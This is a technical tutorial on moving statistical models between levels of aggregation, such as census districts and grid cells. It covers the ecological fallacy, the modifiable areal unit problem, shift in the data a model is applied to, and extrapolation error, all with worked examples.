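# When a model trained at one level of aggregation is applied at another: how it fails and how to check it first

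## What it means to move a model between levels of aggregation

Moving a model between levels of aggregation means fitting it to units of one size and using it to make predictions for units of another. A unit is whatever each record in the data describes, such as a person, a field, a county, a month or one square of a grid. People usually move a model this way because they lack the data to refit it at the level where they want predictions.

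Population mapping is a standard example. Census offices publish head counts by district, but planners of a vaccination campaign need to know how many people live in each 100-metre square. Stevens, Gaughan and colleagues (2015) made maps of this kind for Kenya, Vietnam and Cambodia in *Disaggregating Census Data for Population Mapping Using Random Forests*. They trained a random forest (a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, here 500) to predict the logarithm of each census unit's population density from about forty variables, including night-time lights, elevation, rainfall, land cover and distance to roads. These variables came as fine grids, which they reduced to one value per census unit. Kenya had 505 units in the coarser version of the exercise and 6,622 in the finer.

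To make the map, they used the random forest to predict the population density of each roughly 100-metre cell from that cell's description, although the training data included no head counts for individual cells. They then divided each unit's official count among its cells in proportion to the predicted densities, so that the cells add up to the census figure. WorldPop, a population-mapping group at the University of Southampton, still uses this method, as its handbook chapter *Top-Down Population Modelling* explains.

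In this example, the census unit is the training level, the size and kind of unit on which the modellers fitted the model. The 100-metre cell is the target level, the size and kind of unit for which they want predictions. Scale transfer means applying the model at the target level without refitting it there. The standard for judging a scale transfer is a target-trained model, one fitted and tested on units of the target size. Nobody can build such a model where no office has counted people by cell. Stevens and colleagues warned that the forest's error estimate, which concerns census units, might not hold for cells.

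### What a single recorded value describes

The support of a recorded value is the area, period or group of individuals that it describes. *Spatial Data Science Languages* (Pebesma, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a value can describe an area. The soil type on a soil map holds at every point of its polygon, so if the polygon is cut in half, both halves keep the type. Population density summarises the whole polygon, so the density of each half is unknown after the cut. Changing the level of aggregation causes problems with summaries like this. Statisticians call the general difficulty the change-of-support problem, and some papers, such as *A Criterion for Aggregation Error for Multivariate Spatial Data* (Daw, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), use "source support" and "target support" for roughly what training level and target level mean here.

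Most coarse values come from averaging, summing or sampling less often, and each changes a model's inputs differently. For example, a rain gauge might record 12 millimetres between three and four in the afternoon and none during the rest of the day.

Averaging over the day gives 0.5 millimetres per hour, a rate that did not occur in any hour. A set of daily averages keeps the between-unit variation, the differences among the averages of the coarse units (wet days versus dry days). It discards the within-unit variation, the differences among the members of one coarse unit (the hours of one day), so the cloudburst no longer appears in the data.

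Summing gives 12 millimetres. A sum loses the same detail as an average, and it also grows with the size of the unit. A model fitted to county totals is therefore trained on values in the tens of thousands but receives values in the tens when applied to grid cells. Dividing by area or duration, as Stevens and colleagues did with their head counts, corrects for the difference in size but does not restore the lost detail.

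Sampling rainfall once a day, at noon, gives zero if it is dry at that moment. Sampling doesn't smooth the readings, so unless rain is more common at some hours than others, a year of noon readings will have the same mix of dry moments and downpours as a year of readings by the minute. Sampling does drop the readings in between, so any input computed from neighbouring readings, such as how fast a storm builds, will come out differently. The same goes for a satellite picture thinned to every tenth pixel.

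Modellers can easily mistake one kind of value for another. The CF Conventions, a metadata standard for climate and forecast data, treat a rainfall amount as a sum over the period but a rainfall rate, by default, as the value at an instant. Most stored rates are means, so the standard recommends that data producers say so explicitly. Pebesma and colleagues found that metadata about support are often scattered and incomplete, and that Python, unlike one widely used R package, has no built-in way to carry them with the data. The modeller therefore has to find out by hand which kind of value a dataset holds.

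Even a plain average requires a choice of weights. If a county consists of a large empty forest and one smoky town, its average air is clean when weighted by area and dirty when weighted by population. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026), a review of spatial statistics, notes that in disease mapping, the meaning of an estimated exposure effect depends on how analysts predicted and aggregated the exposure. Yes-or-no inputs also require a choice about how to summarise them. Stevens and colleagues used the majority value, so a district with two-fifths of its land built up would have entered the training data as not built up.

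### Coarse to fine, and fine to coarse

Models are more often moved from coarse units to fine ones than the reverse, because official statistics are mostly published for coarse units. According to *Puffin* (Jobanputra, Vollmer and Großmann, 2026), offices publish one total per census tract or county to protect people's privacy and because surveying at a finer scale is expensive. Enumerators typically work through areas of about 500 people, according to *Spatially disaggregated population estimates*, but census offices usually release the results only for districts or subdistricts. Offices that do publish fine data make them less exact. Statistics Netherlands, for example, gives counts for 100-metre cells in multiples of five and suppresses any cell with fewer than five people, according to *Hyperscaling of spatial fluctuations constrains the development of urban populations* (2026).

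Someone with fine data who wants coarse predictions can add the data up and fit a new model at the coarse level, but splitting coarse data into finer units requires a model.

Downscaling means predicting values for fine units from data recorded for coarse ones. Many downscaling methods require the fine values to add up to the known coarse value, as Stevens and colleagues did. The difficulty depends on both levels, not only on the ratio between them. Jobanputra and colleagues divided squares around Berlin into four, and their method captured far more of the pattern within the squares when it went from 10-kilometre squares to 5-kilometre ones than when it went from 200-metre squares to 100-metre ones.

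A model moves in the reverse direction, from fine to coarse, when a relation measured on individuals or small plots is applied to a region. An agronomist may know how yield responds to rain on single plots but have only district-average rainfall. Aggregation is routine for data even when no model is involved. In *Integrating Data Across Misaligned Spatial Units*, Zhukov, Byers and colleagues (2023) reviewed subnational research in leading political science journals since 2010 and found that 20% of the articles changed the support of key variables. In their tests with election data, errors were smallest when they added up small units that fit neatly inside large ones, and largest when they split large units whose boundaries cut across the small ones. Those tests measured errors in the converted data, not in a model applied to them. A plot-level yield model can still go badly wrong with district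 averages, because the averages hide the dry plots.

One level of aggregation can be finer than another in some places and coarser in others. Zhukov and colleagues point out that US congressional districts are smaller than counties in big cities but larger in the countryside, so applying a county-level model to districts involves both disaggregation and aggregation.

### What can shift

Machine-learning researchers distinguish several ways in which the data a model is used on can differ from its training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs but the relation of output to input stays the same. Under concept shift, that relation differs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of concept shift in which two newspapers may print the same mix of articles, but which articles count as local news depends on where the newspaper is.

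A change of level can cause covariate shift without changing the relation between input and output. Suppose every resident of a town uses 100 litres of water a day. Street averages run from two to three residents per household, while single households have between one and seven. The relation is 100 litres per head at both levels, and only the range of the input has widened. Whether the wider range causes errors depends on the model. A straight line fitted to the street averages correctly predicts 700 litres for a household of seven. A random forest fitted to the same data can only average outputs from its training set, so it predicts at most 300. The same limit applies to the population maps, where no cell can receive a density above that of the densest census unit in the training data before the sharing-out step.

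Averaging can also change the relation between inputs and output, even when the physical process stays the same. For example, fields might yield two tonnes per hectare if they get at least 500 millimetres of rain and nothing if they get less. A district where half the fields get 400 millimetres and half get 600 has an average rainfall of 500 millimetres and an average yield of one tonne per hectare. A model trained on such districts learns to predict one tonne per hectare at 500 millimetres, a yield that no field produces. Rainfall also varies more among fields than among district averages, so both the inputs and the relation shift when this model is applied to fields.

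Concept shift can occur even when the inputs barely change. Mean annual temperature hardly varies within a small district, so each cell has about the same temperature as its district. But the cells' population densities may range from zero to many thousands, so any given temperature corresponds to a much wider spread of densities among cells than among districts.

Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to tell apart where the inputs at the target level fall outside the training range. If no census district is entirely built up, the district data contain no information about density in a cell that is. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value in such a region, because the training data contain no outcomes there to compare. They compare outcomes at neighbouring inputs instead of identical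 ones. (They use "support" for the set of input values that can occur, a different sense from the one above.) This problem matters a good deal for changes of level, because averaging narrows the range of the inputs and moving to finer units widens it again.

Noise also changes with the level of aggregation. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but they remain in full at the fine level, which also has its own sources of error. Michler, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data*, list sources such as displaced household coordinates, approximate plot boundaries and satellite products that are noisier at fine resolution, and they warn that assigning values at the finest available scale can create false precision. The noise floor of a level is the error that would remain there even if someone knew the true relation. Part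 of it can be deliberate. The German and US census offices slightly perturb their published fine-scale counts to protect confidentiality, and Jobanputra and colleagues note that this limits the accuracy any method can reach.

### Three older names for the problem

Social scientists and geographers met these difficulties long before machine learning, and their vocabulary is still in use.

The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relation found among group averages also holds among the members of the groups. "Ecological" here refers to collective units, not to nature. In a classic 1950 demonstration, the sociologist William S. Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were, on average, less literate than other residents. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) reports that parties to US voting-rights cases still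 rely on methods that use district totals to infer how racial groups voted, sometimes without asking whether the fallacy applies. Any scale transfer from coarse to fine risks this fallacy. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own maps, and argue that forcing the cells to match the official counts keeps the resulting bias small.

The converse error, usually called the atomistic or individualistic fallacy, is to assume that a relation among individuals also holds among groups. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) gives a hypothetical example. Within each country, people with higher incomes are less likely to die of heart disease. Richer countries could still have higher death rates from heart disease if people there eat more fast food and red meat. A model fitted to individuals in one country would then wrongly predict lower death rates in richer countries.

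The modifiable areal unit problem is that statistical results change when an analyst regroups the same data into units of another size or shape. Zhukov and colleagues distinguish a scale effect, which comes from the size of the units, from a zoning effect, which comes from where the boundaries run. *Regionalization of Multiscale Spatial Processes using a Criterion for Spatial Aggregation Error* (Bradley, Wikle and Holan, 2015) illustrates the scale effect with household incomes. New York looks moderately well off on a map of states, but a map of counties shows high incomes clustered near Manhattan. The zoning effect is easier to overlook when a model is transferred. Census boundaries are often unrelated to what is being mapped, so what a model learns from district data depends partly on where those boundaries were drawn.

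### Level, place and period

Changing the level of aggregation differs from changing the place or period. A model moved between Kenya's districts and its grid cells can fail even though the country and census year stay the same. Moving a model from Kenyan districts to Ugandan districts changes the place but not the level. Real projects often combine such moves. Stevens and colleagues used United Nations growth rates to project their maps to 2020, starting from a 1999 census for Kenya, so their Kenya map involved a change of two decades as well as a change of level.

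Mixed moves make results hard to interpret. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (Zhang, Cleary and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of inputs for estimating US population. One was ordinary map layers, such as night-time lights and buildings, and the other was embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of places that a neural network had produced from search trends, maps, activity levels, weather and air quality. In random forests, the embeddings did better for ZIP-code areas, with a median R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.76 against 0.67 for the map layers. When the researchers aggregated the inputs and population to counties, the map layers did better, at 0.75 against 0.66.

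They take this as evidence that the embeddings do not carry over well to coarser units. That may be right, but the county test also held out one whole state at a time, so both the coarser units and the unfamiliar states could have affected the results. A county test with every state represented in the training data would have helped to separate the two effects.

### The questions to ask, in order

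Someone who has to decide whether to trust a transferred model faces five questions. The order below puts the cheap ones first.

1. What did averaging change? The answer starts with how the coarse values arose (average, sum or sample, and with what weights), and an analyst can work out much of it on paper.
2. How much error could follow? The within-unit variation of the inputs, together with how sharply the model's output bends, gives a rough size before anyone has measured a single outcome at the target level.
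3. Do the inputs look different at the target level? This takes inputs only, and those are often plentiful, since satellites cover every cell whether or not a census-taker has been there.
4. Does the model work at the target level? Only measured outcomes for some target units can settle this, and they are the expensive part.
5. If it does not work, what can be done? The choices run from tying the predictions to known totals, through retraining with some fine data, to publishing nothing below the level at which the model has earned trust.

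## Working out what averaging did to the data

Some simple algebra shows how much averaging narrows the range of a model's inputs and changes the relation the model learns. In an invented example, a country has many districts, each with 100 farms. A modeller wants to predict each farm's harvest, in sacks of grain per hectare, from its fertiliser use, in bags per hectare, but has only the district averages of both. All quantities below are differences from the national average, so a farm at +3 uses three more bags per hectare than the average farm.

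### How much an average varies

A farm's fertiliser use has a group part, which all farms in the district share, and an individual part, which is the farm's departure from the district's level. The group part has variance B and the individual part has variance W. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) If the two parts are unrelated, the variance of fertiliser use among all farms is B + W.

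Averaging over the n farms in a district leaves the group part unchanged, because every farm in the district shares it. The individual parts partly cancel, because some farms are above the district's level and others below. The average of n unrelated quantities has 1/n of the variance of a single one, so the district averages have variance B + W/n.

If B is 1 and W is 9, districts typically differ by about one bag and farms in the same district by about three. The variance is then 10 among farms but 1 + 9/100 = 1.09 among district averages, so averaging has removed 89% of it.

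The standard deviation of the training inputs is 1.04 bags, so nearly all the districts lie within 2.1 bags of the national average. If both parts are normally distributed, about 51% of farms lie outside that range, where the model had almost no training data.

### Two slopes in one dataset

The harvest may respond differently to the two parts. Suppose that within a district, one more bag of fertiliser goes with two more sacks of grain, so the within-group slope w is 2. Between districts, one more bag goes with only half a sack more, so the between-group slope b is 0.5. Fertiliser works equally well everywhere in this country, but districts with poor soil use more of it, and the poor soil cancels most of the gain.

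The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Among district averages, the group part contributes bB to the covariance and the individual parts contribute wW/n, which gives

slope fitted to group means = (bB + wW/n) / (B + W/n)

Among farms, the individual parts count in full:

best slope for individuals = (bB + wW) / (B + W)

Each slope is an average of b and w, weighted by the share of the input's variance that comes from each part. The individual parts account for only 8% of the variance among district averages, so the best slope for districts is 0.68/1.09 = 0.62, which is close to b. They account for 90% of the variance among farms, so the best slope for farms is 18.5/10 = 1.85.

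In an average district, a farm that uses three more bags than its neighbours harvests six more sacks. The best line for farms predicts 5.6 more sacks, while the line from the district data predicts 1.9. Across all farms, using the district line's slope adds about 15 (the squared difference between the slopes times the variance of the farms' inputs) to the mean squared error. The best line already has an error of about 2, because no single slope fits both parts, so the total is about 17, plus any noise in the harvests. On the district averages, the district line has an error of about 0.2, and the modeller could not detect the problem from the district data.

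More districts would not help, because the lines would have these slopes even with unlimited data. With B, W, b and w unchanged, adding farms to each district makes the problem worse, as the table shows.

| Farms averaged per district | Variance of the averages | Slope fitted to the averages | Added squared error on farms | Farms beyond two training standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.85 | 0 | 5% |
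| 10 | 1.90 | 1.21 | 4 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 15 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 18 | 53% |

A model fitted to farms can also fail on district averages. Applying the farm slope of 1.85 to districts would give a mean squared error of 1.8. That is about three times the error from predicting the national average for every district, which would be 0.61, the variance of district harvests. The error of 1.8 is small only in comparison with 17.

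### When the slope transfers exactly

If soil is equally good everywhere, b and w are both 2. The formulas then give a slope of 2 × 1.09/1.09 = 2 for district averages and 20/10 = 2 for farms. The slope transfers exactly, even though the inputs have shifted as much as before and 51% of farms still lie beyond two training standard deviations. This is covariate shift without concept shift, as in the earlier example of household water use. The fertiliser figures alone would not distinguish this country from the one with poor soils.

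Grouping at random has the same result, because then the groups share nothing and B is zero. *Aggregation Bias*, a chapter of an online statistics text, simulates 1,000 people whose consumption rises by 0.5 for each unit of income, and divides them arbitrarily into 100 neighbourhoods of ten. The fitted slope was 0.54 for people and 0.60 for neighbourhood averages. The chapter presents this as an example of aggregation bias, but chance is enough to explain the gap, since the second slope has a standard error of 0.05 and the neighbourhoods had no influence on anything. The grouping did make the estimate about three times less precise.

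### Curved relations

A nonlinear model can fail at another level of aggregation even when the same relation holds in every group. Suppose the ideal dose of fertiliser is the national average, and a farm's lost harvest, y, is the square of the difference, x, between its dose and the ideal. Then y = x² for every farm in every district.

The average loss in a district is the square of the district's average dose plus the variance among its farms. That variance is W(1 − 1/n) = 8.91, slightly less than W because it is measured around the district's own average. A flexible model fitted to the district data therefore learns y = x² + 8.91. Its prediction is 8.91 sacks too high for every farm, including a farm at exactly the ideal dose, where the true loss is zero.

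A modeller who learned y = x² on farms and applied it to district averages would be wrong by the same amount in the other direction. The model would predict no loss for a district whose average dose is ideal, even though its farms lose about nine sacks each by using too much or too little.

This is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its outputs is at least as high as its output at the average input. If it bends downwards, the inequality reverses. When harvests level off as farms add more fertiliser, the curve bends downwards, so a model fitted to district averages would predict too little for individual farms.

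These errors all have the same sign, so they do not cancel when the predictions are added up. The farms in the example lose 10 sacks on average, but the predictions average 18.9. The example is simpler than most real data because farms vary by the same amount in every district. If farms vary more in districts with high doses, the excess differs between districts, and the learned curve has the wrong shape as well as the wrong height.

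### Neighbours that resemble each other

The term W/n depends on the individual parts being unrelated, and on a map they rarely are. Farms along the same river share soil and water even when the rest of the district does not. If the individual parts of two farms in a district have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over n farms is

(W/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With W = 9 and n = 100, a correlation of only 0.1 raises W's contribution to the variance of the average from 0.09 to 0.98. Shared variation has the same effect as moving part of W into B.

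Real data can be far from the W/n rule. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) compares two levels of census data for Washington, D.C., which has 433 block groups nested inside 188 tracts. The standard deviation of the non-white share of the population was 0.3436 among block groups and 0.3270 among tracts, so merging the block groups into tracts removed about 9% of the variance. The W/n rule implies a loss of about 57% if the same block groups were merged at random, 2.3 at a time. The actual loss was smaller because neighbouring block groups in Washington are so alike that the average of two or three is close to each of them.

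*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, simulated 400 areas with pairs of variables, setting both their correlation and their degree of clustering. A program then merged neighbouring areas at random into 40 larger ones, 1,000 times. Merging unrelated areas ten at a time should leave about 10% of the covariance between two variables. In the simulation, 41% remained when neighbouring areas had similar values and 3% when they tended to differ. The chapter reports that variances behaved similarly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) also used simulation in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem*, and found that averaging barely changes means but strongly changes variances, by an amount that depends on the initial clustering.

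One rule holds however the values cluster. Geostatisticians, who estimate quantities such as ore grades from scattered samples, use it to move between points and blocks:

total variance = average variance within blocks + variance between block averages

To see why, write each value's distance from the overall mean as its distance from its block's average plus the distance of that average from the overall mean. Then square and average. The cross term disappears, because distances from a block's own average sum to zero within the block. (If blocks differ in size, larger ones need proportionally more weight.)

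Four values are enough to show what follows. Take 1, 3, 7 and 9, whose mean is 5 and whose variance is 10, and put them into blocks of two:

| Blocks | Block averages | Variance between blocks | Variance within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, 7 and 9 | 2 and 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 and 7, 3 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 9, 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 |

The total is 10 in every case, but the averages keep 90%, 10% or none of it. They keep more when similar values are clustered in the same block, as in the top row. B and W therefore depend on the units as well as the variable, so an analyst who merges districts into provinces has to recalculate them.

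Bradley and colleagues also define a block's value as the average over its area. They prove that aggregation is harmless for every statistic only if the patterns that make up the variable are constant within each block. Almost no real variable meets that condition, so they and others measure how far a variable is from meeting it.

### Correlations that grow, shrink and change sign

As with variance, the covariance of two variables among individuals is the covariance of their group averages plus their average covariance within groups, and averaging discards the second term. Unlike variance, covariance can be negative, so the discarded term may have the opposite sign to the one that remains.

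This explains the reversal, mentioned earlier, in the correlation between immigration and literacy in Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten and over to calculate how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth at three levels of aggregation.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
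|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Of the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. If those rates had been the same everywhere, states with more immigrants would have had more illiteracy. The correlation across states was negative, so immigrants must have lived mostly in states where people were more literate for other reasons. In the notation used above, w is positive and b is negative.

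Robinson derived a formula that connects the levels. Let r be the correlation among all individuals, v the average correlation within areas, and p and q the shares of the two variables' variance that lie between areas. Then

correlation among areas = (r − v√((1 − p)(1 − q))) / √(pq)

Suppose a tenth of each variable's variance lies between areas. If r is 0.20 and v is 0.15, the correlation among areas is (0.20 − 0.135)/0.1 = 0.65. If r is 0.10 and v is 0.20, it is (0.10 − 0.18)/0.1 = −0.8. Dividing by 0.1 magnifies small differences between r and v. Robinson argued that merging areas usually raises the correlation further, because p and q shrink.

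He also showed why nobody can work backwards from the averages. New England had 76,000 Black residents in this age range and 244,000 illiterate ones. Those totals allow any number of illiterate Black residents from 0 to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000. A model trained on areas is given only the totals, which contain no information about the within-group slope beyond the small trace that W/n leaves in the averages.

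Charles Gehlke and Katherine Biehl had noticed the effect of grouping sixteen years earlier. In *Certain Effects of Grouping upon the Size of the Correlation Coefficient in Census Tract Material* (1934), they correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across 252 areas and then merged the areas step by step. The correlation was −0.502 for the original areas, −0.606 for 150 areas and −0.763 for 25. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* points out that a second series in their paper was less regular. It started at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621.

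Correlations often rise when data are grouped, but not always. In the thesis chapter's simulations, the correlation hardly changed when both variables were equally clustered. An original correlation of 0.80 averaged 0.75 after the program merged 400 strongly clustered areas into 40. When the two variables differed in their clustering, moderate correlations tended to rise, while changes in high ones were hard to predict.

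A rising correlation is also weak evidence about the slope. If each farm's harvest in the country where b and w are both 2 has random noise with a variance of 360, the correlation is 0.32 among farms and 0.74 among district averages, because averaging cancels most of the noise. The slope is still 2 at both levels, so a better fit at the coarse level doesn't show whether the model will transfer. A change of sign like Robinson's is evidence that the slopes differ, because noise of this kind cannot reverse a slope.

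Boundaries matter as well as size. Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor (1979), in *A Million or So Correlation Coefficients*, took the 99 counties of Iowa and correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of elderly residents. The correlation among counties was 0.3466. They then combined the counties into six zones in several ways that someone might plausibly choose:

| Six zones formed from | Correlation |
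|---|---|
| Congressional districts | 0.27 |
| A Republican redistricting proposal | 0.48 |
| A Democratic redistricting proposal | 0.63 |
| Functional regions | 0.71 |
| Urban and rural types | 0.86 |

They also looked for the most extreme correlations that any grouping could produce. With 72 zones, the correlations ranged from −0.579 to 0.927. With many smaller numbers of zones, the range was −0.999 to 0.999.

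The extremes in the paper show what is possible more than what a census office is likely to publish. The thesis chapter reran the experiment with artificial variables that had the same correlation and similar clustering on the map of Iowa, using 1,000 random groupings for each number of zones. For one of the more variable pairs, every correlation with 45 zones was between 0.15 and 0.49. With ten zones, the correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.90, although about two-thirds would have been between −0.04 and 0.48. A model trained on dozens of ordinary districts is therefore fairly safe from the worst of the zoning effect, unlike one trained on ten provinces.

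Wong describes a practical response, which is to repeat the analysis on several sets of units and report the range of results. A modeller with only district data can still do this by merging the districts in different ways and refitting. If the slope changes a lot, b and w probably differ, or the relation is curved. A stable slope is less informative, because none of the fits includes the variation within districts.

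### A worksheet for the inputs

An analyst can answer three questions for each input before looking at any outcome at the target level.

1. How did the coarse value arise? Record whether it is an average, a sum, a sample or a majority value, how many members it covers, and what weights went into it. In Wong's data, Washington as a whole was 69% non-white, but the average over its ZIP-code areas, unweighted by population, was 56%.

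2. How much of the variation did averaging remove? Divide the variance among training units by the variance among target units. If the input exists only for coarse units, a published figure for the spread within them will do, since the two variances add up to the total. W/n is a last resort, for groups whose members have nothing in common beyond the group part.

3. What could act between groups but not within them? Some candidates are background differences that happen to go with the input, like the poor soil above. Others are effects of the group itself. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* notes that a group's characteristics can influence an individual's outcome, which sociologists call a group effect. A child's risk of measles, for example, depends on how many other children in the district have had the vaccine as well as on the child's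 own vaccination.

For the invented country, with two more inputs added, the answers might look like this:

| Input | How the coarse value arose | Share of variance kept | What could act between districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | Average of 100 farms, each counted equally | 1.09 of 10, or 11% | Districts with poor soil use more |
| Rainfall | Average of weather-grid cells, weighted by area | 8.1 of 9.0, or 90% | Wetter districts may grow other varieties |
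| Irrigation | Share of farms with irrigation | 0.01 of 0.21, or 5% | Heavy use upstream leaves less water for everyone |

Rainfall needs the least attention, because its spread is nearly the same across farms as across districts. Averaging removed most of the variation in fertiliser and irrigation, and b and w could plausibly differ for both. Irrigation has a further problem, because the district shares are all near 30%, while the model's input for each farm is either 0 or 1.

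## Estimating how much error the move can add

A transferred model makes errors on target units for three reasons. Outcomes contain noise that no model could predict, the relation between inputs and outcomes may differ from the one the model learned, and some inputs may lie outside the range of the training data.

For squared error, noise separates exactly from the rest. Let m(x) be the true average outcome y of target units with input x, and f(x) the model's prediction for them. Then

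mean squared error = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − f(x))²

The noise floor is the average of (y − m(x))², and the added error is the average of (m(x) − f(x))². Target units inside the training range contribute to the added error if the relation has changed or the original fit was poor. Units outside the range contribute if the model extrapolates badly.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a different three-way split. It attributes the change in a model's error between two datasets to a larger share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training. In one example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia fell from 70% accuracy to 61% when used in Maryland. The method compares the model's error on similar inputs in both datasets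 and attributes any difference to a changed relation. Noisier outcomes also raise that error, so after a move to finer units the method would count the extra noise as a changed relation. The common two-way split into covariate shift and outcome shift, the starting point of *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), has the same limitation. It therefore makes sense to estimate the noise floor first.

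### Noise that averaging had hidden

In the earlier country where both slopes are 2, suppose each farm's harvest has random noise with a variance of 40. Fertiliser use has a variance of 10 among farms, so the part of the harvest that depends on it has a variance of 2² × 10 = 40. A perfect model explains 40/80, or 50%, of the variance among farms. Among averages of 100 farms, fertiliser use has a variance of 1.09, so the part of the harvest that depends on it has a variance of 2² × 1.09 = 4.36, while the noise has a variance of 40/100 = 0.4. The same model explains 4.36/4.76, or 92%, of the variance among these averages.

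The size of the fall in R² is a poor guide to whether a transfer has failed. Here R² has fallen from 92% to 50% although nothing is wrong with the model. In the country with poor soils, with the same noise added, the district line's R² falls only from 42% on districts to 25% on farms, yet its slope is only a third of the best slope for farms.

Comparing the error with the noise floor is more useful. In the first country, the error on farms is 40 and so is the floor. In the second, the error is 57 and the floor is 42. (The floor is slightly higher there because a farm's fertiliser use does not reveal how much of it is due to poor soil.)

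Prediction intervals suffer more than R² does. A modeller who sets a 95% interval from the noise in district averages gets the prediction plus or minus 1.24 sacks. The noise in a single farm's harvest has a standard deviation of 6.3 sacks, so only 16% of farms fall inside that interval. A correct interval would be ten times as wide. In general, the district interval is too narrow for individuals by a factor of √n, where n is the number of farms averaged:

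| Farms averaged per district | Farms inside the "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

These figures assume that the noise in one farm's harvest is unrelated to that in its neighbours', but hail and pests often hit neighbouring farms together. If the noise in any two farms of a district has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the noise in the district average is 4.36 instead of 0.4. The perfect model then has an R² of 50% at both levels, and the district interval covers 48% of farms.

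Shared noise also makes it harder to estimate the floor from district data. When noise is independent, an analyst can multiply the variance of the district residuals by 100 to recover the farm-level value of 40. With a correlation of 0.1, the same calculation gives 436. Districts of different sizes help separate the two kinds of noise, because independent noise shrinks as 1/n and shared noise does not. In a plot of squared residuals against 1/n, the slope roughly estimates the independent noise, and the intercept reflects shared noise and any misfit of the model.

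For a yes-or-no outcome, the rates determine the lowest possible mean squared error. If 30% of otherwise similar people have had a vaccine, the best prediction for each of them is 0.3, and its mean squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. When the same prediction is used for averages of 100 such people, the mean squared error is 0.0021.

Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances*, proved an upper limit on individual-level error for a favourable setting, where the modeller lacks only the individual outcomes, not the inputs, and people are assigned at random to groups of k. Given enough groups, the squared error on individuals is very likely to be at most 16k times the squared error on group averages. For groups of 100, that is a factor of 1,600. Independent noise alone produces a factor of 100, so any such limit must depend on group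 size, as the paper also shows with an example. Real districts are not random groups, and the limit does not cover differences between districts, such as poor soil.

### Inputs beyond the training range

Outside the training range, a linear model's predictions continue along the fitted line, while a tree-based model's predictions stay constant, as in the earlier example of household water use.

In the country where both slopes are 2, predictions that stay flat beyond the training range would add about 6.2 to the mean squared error, compared with a variance of 40 in the part of the harvest that depends on fertiliser. This estimate assumes a few hundred districts, whose most extreme averages of fertiliser use lie about three training standard deviations, or 3.1 bags, from the national average. It also assumes that the model is perfect up to that distance and flat beyond it, where about 32%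 of farms lie. A farm that uses nine bags more than average, for example, harvests 18 extra sacks, but the model predicts 6.3 extra. With only about 30 districts, the extremes would lie nearer two standard deviations from the average, and the added error would be about 12.

A real forest would probably do worse, because averaging makes its predictions level off before they reach the most extreme training output. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on tables they generated from school mathematics problems, in which the inputs determine the output exactly. They trained each model on the 80% of rows with the lowest outputs and tested it on the rest. R² is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average output of the test rows.

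| Model | Median R² over 100 problems |
|---|---|
| Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula | 1.00 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 0.94 |
| TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained on many tables | 0.76 |
| Straight line | −0.76 |
| TabM, a neural network trained on each table | −1.18 |
| The largest training output, predicted for every row | −1.67 |
| Random forest | −4.30 |

The forest did worse than a constant. The straight line also did badly, presumably because many of the problems involve multiplying or dividing the inputs. TabPFN's median R² was 0.999 when the test rows came from the same range as the training rows, but that did not guarantee accuracy beyond that range. In 82% of the test rows, every main input stayed within its training range, so the test isolates the effect of outputs beyond the training range.

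Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments, such networks extrapolated linear relations well but curved ones poorly.

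*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of unit by training small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network that continues at this slope predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in modern language models, kept growing in both directions but far too slowly. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

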